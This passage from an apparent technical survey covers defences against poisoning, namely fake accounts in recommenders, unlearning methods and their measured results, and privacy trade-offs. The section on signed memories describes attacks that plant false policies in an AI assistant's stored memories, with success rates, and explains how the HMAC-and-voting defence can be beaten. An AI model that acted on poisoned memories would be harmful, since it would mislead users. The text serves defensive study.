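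The method would need several changes to work for a recommender. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently, but fake accounts work together. If five genuine users give an item 2 stars and 50 fake ones give it 5, dropping one fake account moves the average only from 4.73 to 4.72. Without trusted data, the other 49 would also be in the evaluation set and make the inflated rating look correct. The operator would have to group accounts by something an attacker can't easily vary, such as a payment card or a network. For hijacked accounts, it would also have to separate activity before the theft from activity after it, which the experiments did not test because every device was either wholly honest or wholly dishonest.

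Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for promotion attacks, since Lam and Riedl found that they can succeed while barely changing it. An operator could instead look for items that lose most of their recommendations when one group is removed, then ask a verified cohort about those items. The method also requires training a new model for each group. If each model takes a day to train, 1,000 groups would take nearly three years of computing, though many machines could share the work.

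### Removing the data and its effects

Once investigators confirm that an account is fake, they can use the log to find other accounts with the same client or payment card, the events those accounts created, and the models that used them. The fastest repair is to restore the last model trained before the attack, but that model lacks every genuine event since then. The most thorough repair is to delete the bad events and retrain.

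For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. Retraining these recommenders can take up to a day, and the companies do it weekly or monthly, so deleted data may influence recommendations for weeks. Recommendation unlearning is meant to remove that influence sooner.

#### Retraining only part of the model

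*Recommendation Unlearning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced RecEraser, a method that divides the training data into equally sized parts called shards. It trains a separate submodel on each shard, then an aggregator that decides how much weight each submodel gets for each user and item. To delete an event, the operator retrains only the aggregator and the submodel that used the event. RecEraser puts similar users or items in the same shard, because a random division would separate people whose tastes could inform each other's recommendations.

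How much retraining the operator avoids depends on how the fake users are distributed across shards. If 50 of them were scattered at random over ten shards, each shard would have a 0.5% chance of containing none, and the operator would have to retrain almost everything. RecEraser may do better against fake users who were all generated the same way, since it would tend to group them together.

Chen and colleagues found that RecEraser gave better recommendations than two earlier sharding methods. *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023) ranks it last of four methods for recommendation quality, although that paper proposes a competing method, SCIF. *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) points out that RecEraser's preliminary training, which determines the shards, uses all the data. Fake users can therefore influence the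 division into shards, and retraining one submodel does not undo that.

#### Adjusting the finished model

SCIF uses influence functions to estimate how the deleted events changed the model, then reverses the change in one step. Lubitzsch and colleagues compared SCIF with six other fast methods. They left out RecEraser because its running time grows with training set size. They added spam equal to 1% of the training data and removed it in batches of 256 fake users. The table gives SCIF's results for the best model on each dataset. Ranking quality is scored from 0 to 100 and is higher when the items people chose next are near the top of their lists.

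| Data | Quality with spam | After retraining | After SCIF | Time to retrain | SCIF's time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (RSC15) | 41.4 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 24 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| Songs on social media (NowP) | 77.0 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 21 hours | 129 minutes |
| Groceries (TaFeng) | 12.1 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 8 hours | 0.7 minutes |
| Retail (Dunnhumby) | 10.1 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 1.3 hours | 0.4 minutes |

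On the shopping data, SCIF matched retraining and would take about two hours to remove 100 batches, or 25,600 fake users. On the song data, it recovered only about a seventh of the lost quality, and removing ten batches would take as long as retraining. The spam had too little effect on the other two datasets to provide much evidence. Some general-purpose methods did serious harm. One, which adds noise to the model and then repairs it, reduced the shopping recommender's quality almost to zero after many batches.

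The score covers all recommendations, so it does not show whether the promoted items lost their places. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*. They used a 1% bandwagon attack to promote one item in recommenders that generate item codes. On a set of beauty products, the target appeared in about 1% of top-ten lists after the attack, compared with 0.07% after retraining on clean data. Fine-tuning the poisoned model, which means training it further in the ordinary way, removed little of the difference. On sports products and toys, the target's exposure was further from the retrained level after fine-tuning than before.

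Similar items share parts of their codes, so making the target less likely can also push down its neighbours. The researchers found that a model could keep almost all its overall quality while its recommendations of neighbouring items became much worse. Their method simultaneously trains on genuine histories, makes the target less likely after the fake ones, keeps the target from ranking too high for genuine users, and protects the probability of similar items. It kept more than 95% of the retrained model's quality and ran about 1,000 times faster than retraining.

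All these methods need a correct list of what to remove. In the example with 50 fake ratings, removing only 40 of them still leaves an average of 4.0 for an item that genuine users rated 2. The *ERASE* paper also warns that attackers could submit interactions they expect the operator to remove, so that careless unlearning suppresses an item. A seller could do this to a rival's product.

Researchers define approximate unlearning with the same inequality as differential privacy, applied to the unlearned model and a model retrained without the removed data. Most fast unlearning methods do not guarantee that this inequality holds. A model trained with user-level differential privacy already satisfies it for k fake users with parameter kε, ignoring δ, even if the operator does nothing. Because kε is small enough to be useful only when there are few fake users, large attacks still require retraining.

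### Signed memories in assistants

An AI assistant that stores notes between conversations can use signed records to reject notes that bypassed its normal process. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, tested this with an assistant that answers questions about a fictional company's policies. A server holds a secret key K and adds a tag to each new memory:

tag = HMAC_K(content, session, time)

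HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. The assistant ignores any memory whose tag doesn't match.

Sharma planted false policies in 15 scenarios. When the attacker wrote directly to the database without the key, the assistant gave the false answer in 93% to 100% of trials with no defence. The signature check reduced this to zero. The check did not stop an attacker who was a legitimate user, because the server signed the false memories like any others, and the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials.

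A second component limits the influence of any one signed memory. The assistant retrieves 20 memories, answers from five of them chosen at random, and repeats this five times. Another language model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. A single false memory has a one-in-four chance of entering each draw. To win a majority it must enter at least three of the five, so the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

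10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials, the measured rate was 8.0%. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the assistant, which wrote and signed the false memory itself. The success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories. With three false memories among the 20, the limit is 68%. Using both components also takes ten calls to a language model per question instead of one, and it lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. The judging model has to recognise a malicious answer, which is easier in an experiment with known correct answers than in real use. Another method, which compares answers with and without memory, let through only 3.8% of attacks, but it has no proven limit. Sharma calls SMSR the first certified defence against this kind of attack, though *MEMSAD*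 (2026) describes a different method as the first with a formal guarantee.

Sharma recommends replacing the signing key every 30 to 90 days in case someone steals it. This invalidates all older memories, so the assistant can no longer use them. An operator could sign the old memories again, but that would also make any false ones valid again.

### Authentic records of insincere behaviour

A valid signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the person was sincere. A log of the paid reviews on Amazon would show real customers, verified purchases and ordinary phones. Similarly, an assistant that signs its memories would have signed the requests that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

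The log becomes useful once the operator has other evidence. If one buyer admits that a seller paid for a review, the operator can look for other buyers who reached the product through the same unusual link in the same week. Some of them may be genuine customers who followed a link from a friend, so a shared route justifies an investigation but doesn't prove fraud. For an assistant, the operator can use the session number in the tag to find and delete everything that came from one suspicious conversation.

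### Conflicts with privacy

The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. A provenance log records the device, time and route of every click, which reveals much more about a person than a list of ratings. An operator can reduce the intrusion by storing only approximate locations, letting only investigators see the log and deleting details after a fixed period. But if attackers know that the service deletes client details after 90 days, they can register accounts and wait 100 days before using them, by which time the evidence linking the registrations is gone.

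The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. Deleting a record from a simple hash chain makes the chain impossible to verify from that point. The operator can avoid this by keeping only hashes in the chain and storing the records elsewhere, so that a record can be deleted while its hash remains. Somebody could still recover a simple record by hashing guesses until one matches. If they know the account and time, a rating in MovieLens 100K has only 8,410 possible values (1,682 films × 5 ratings), and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

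Logging can also help people exercise this right. The log records which models used a person's data, and an operator needs to know this to be sure of removing the data's influence from all of them.

Differential privacy covers only the output of the private training procedure. If the operator also publishes the log, adding or removing one person's records changes what is published, and no finite ε bounds that change. The operator can publish totals with added noise instead, but this uses some of the privacy budget. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that takes the client or route as an extra input, unless the operator also limits the influence of those fields and adds noise to it.

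Using the log to choose the training data can also weaken the differential privacy guarantee. Suppose an operator discards any group of more than 50 accounts that share a network, and one network has exactly 50. If one more person joins from that network, the operator discards all 51 accounts. That person has removed 50 other users' data, so at ε = 0.1 the limit on their influence rises from a factor of 1.105 to e^5, or about 148. An attacker could use this to exclude a university's or an office's users from the training data. The operator can avoid this by judging each account only on its own record, such as whether it passed a purchase check, because adding one account then changes the training data by at most one account.
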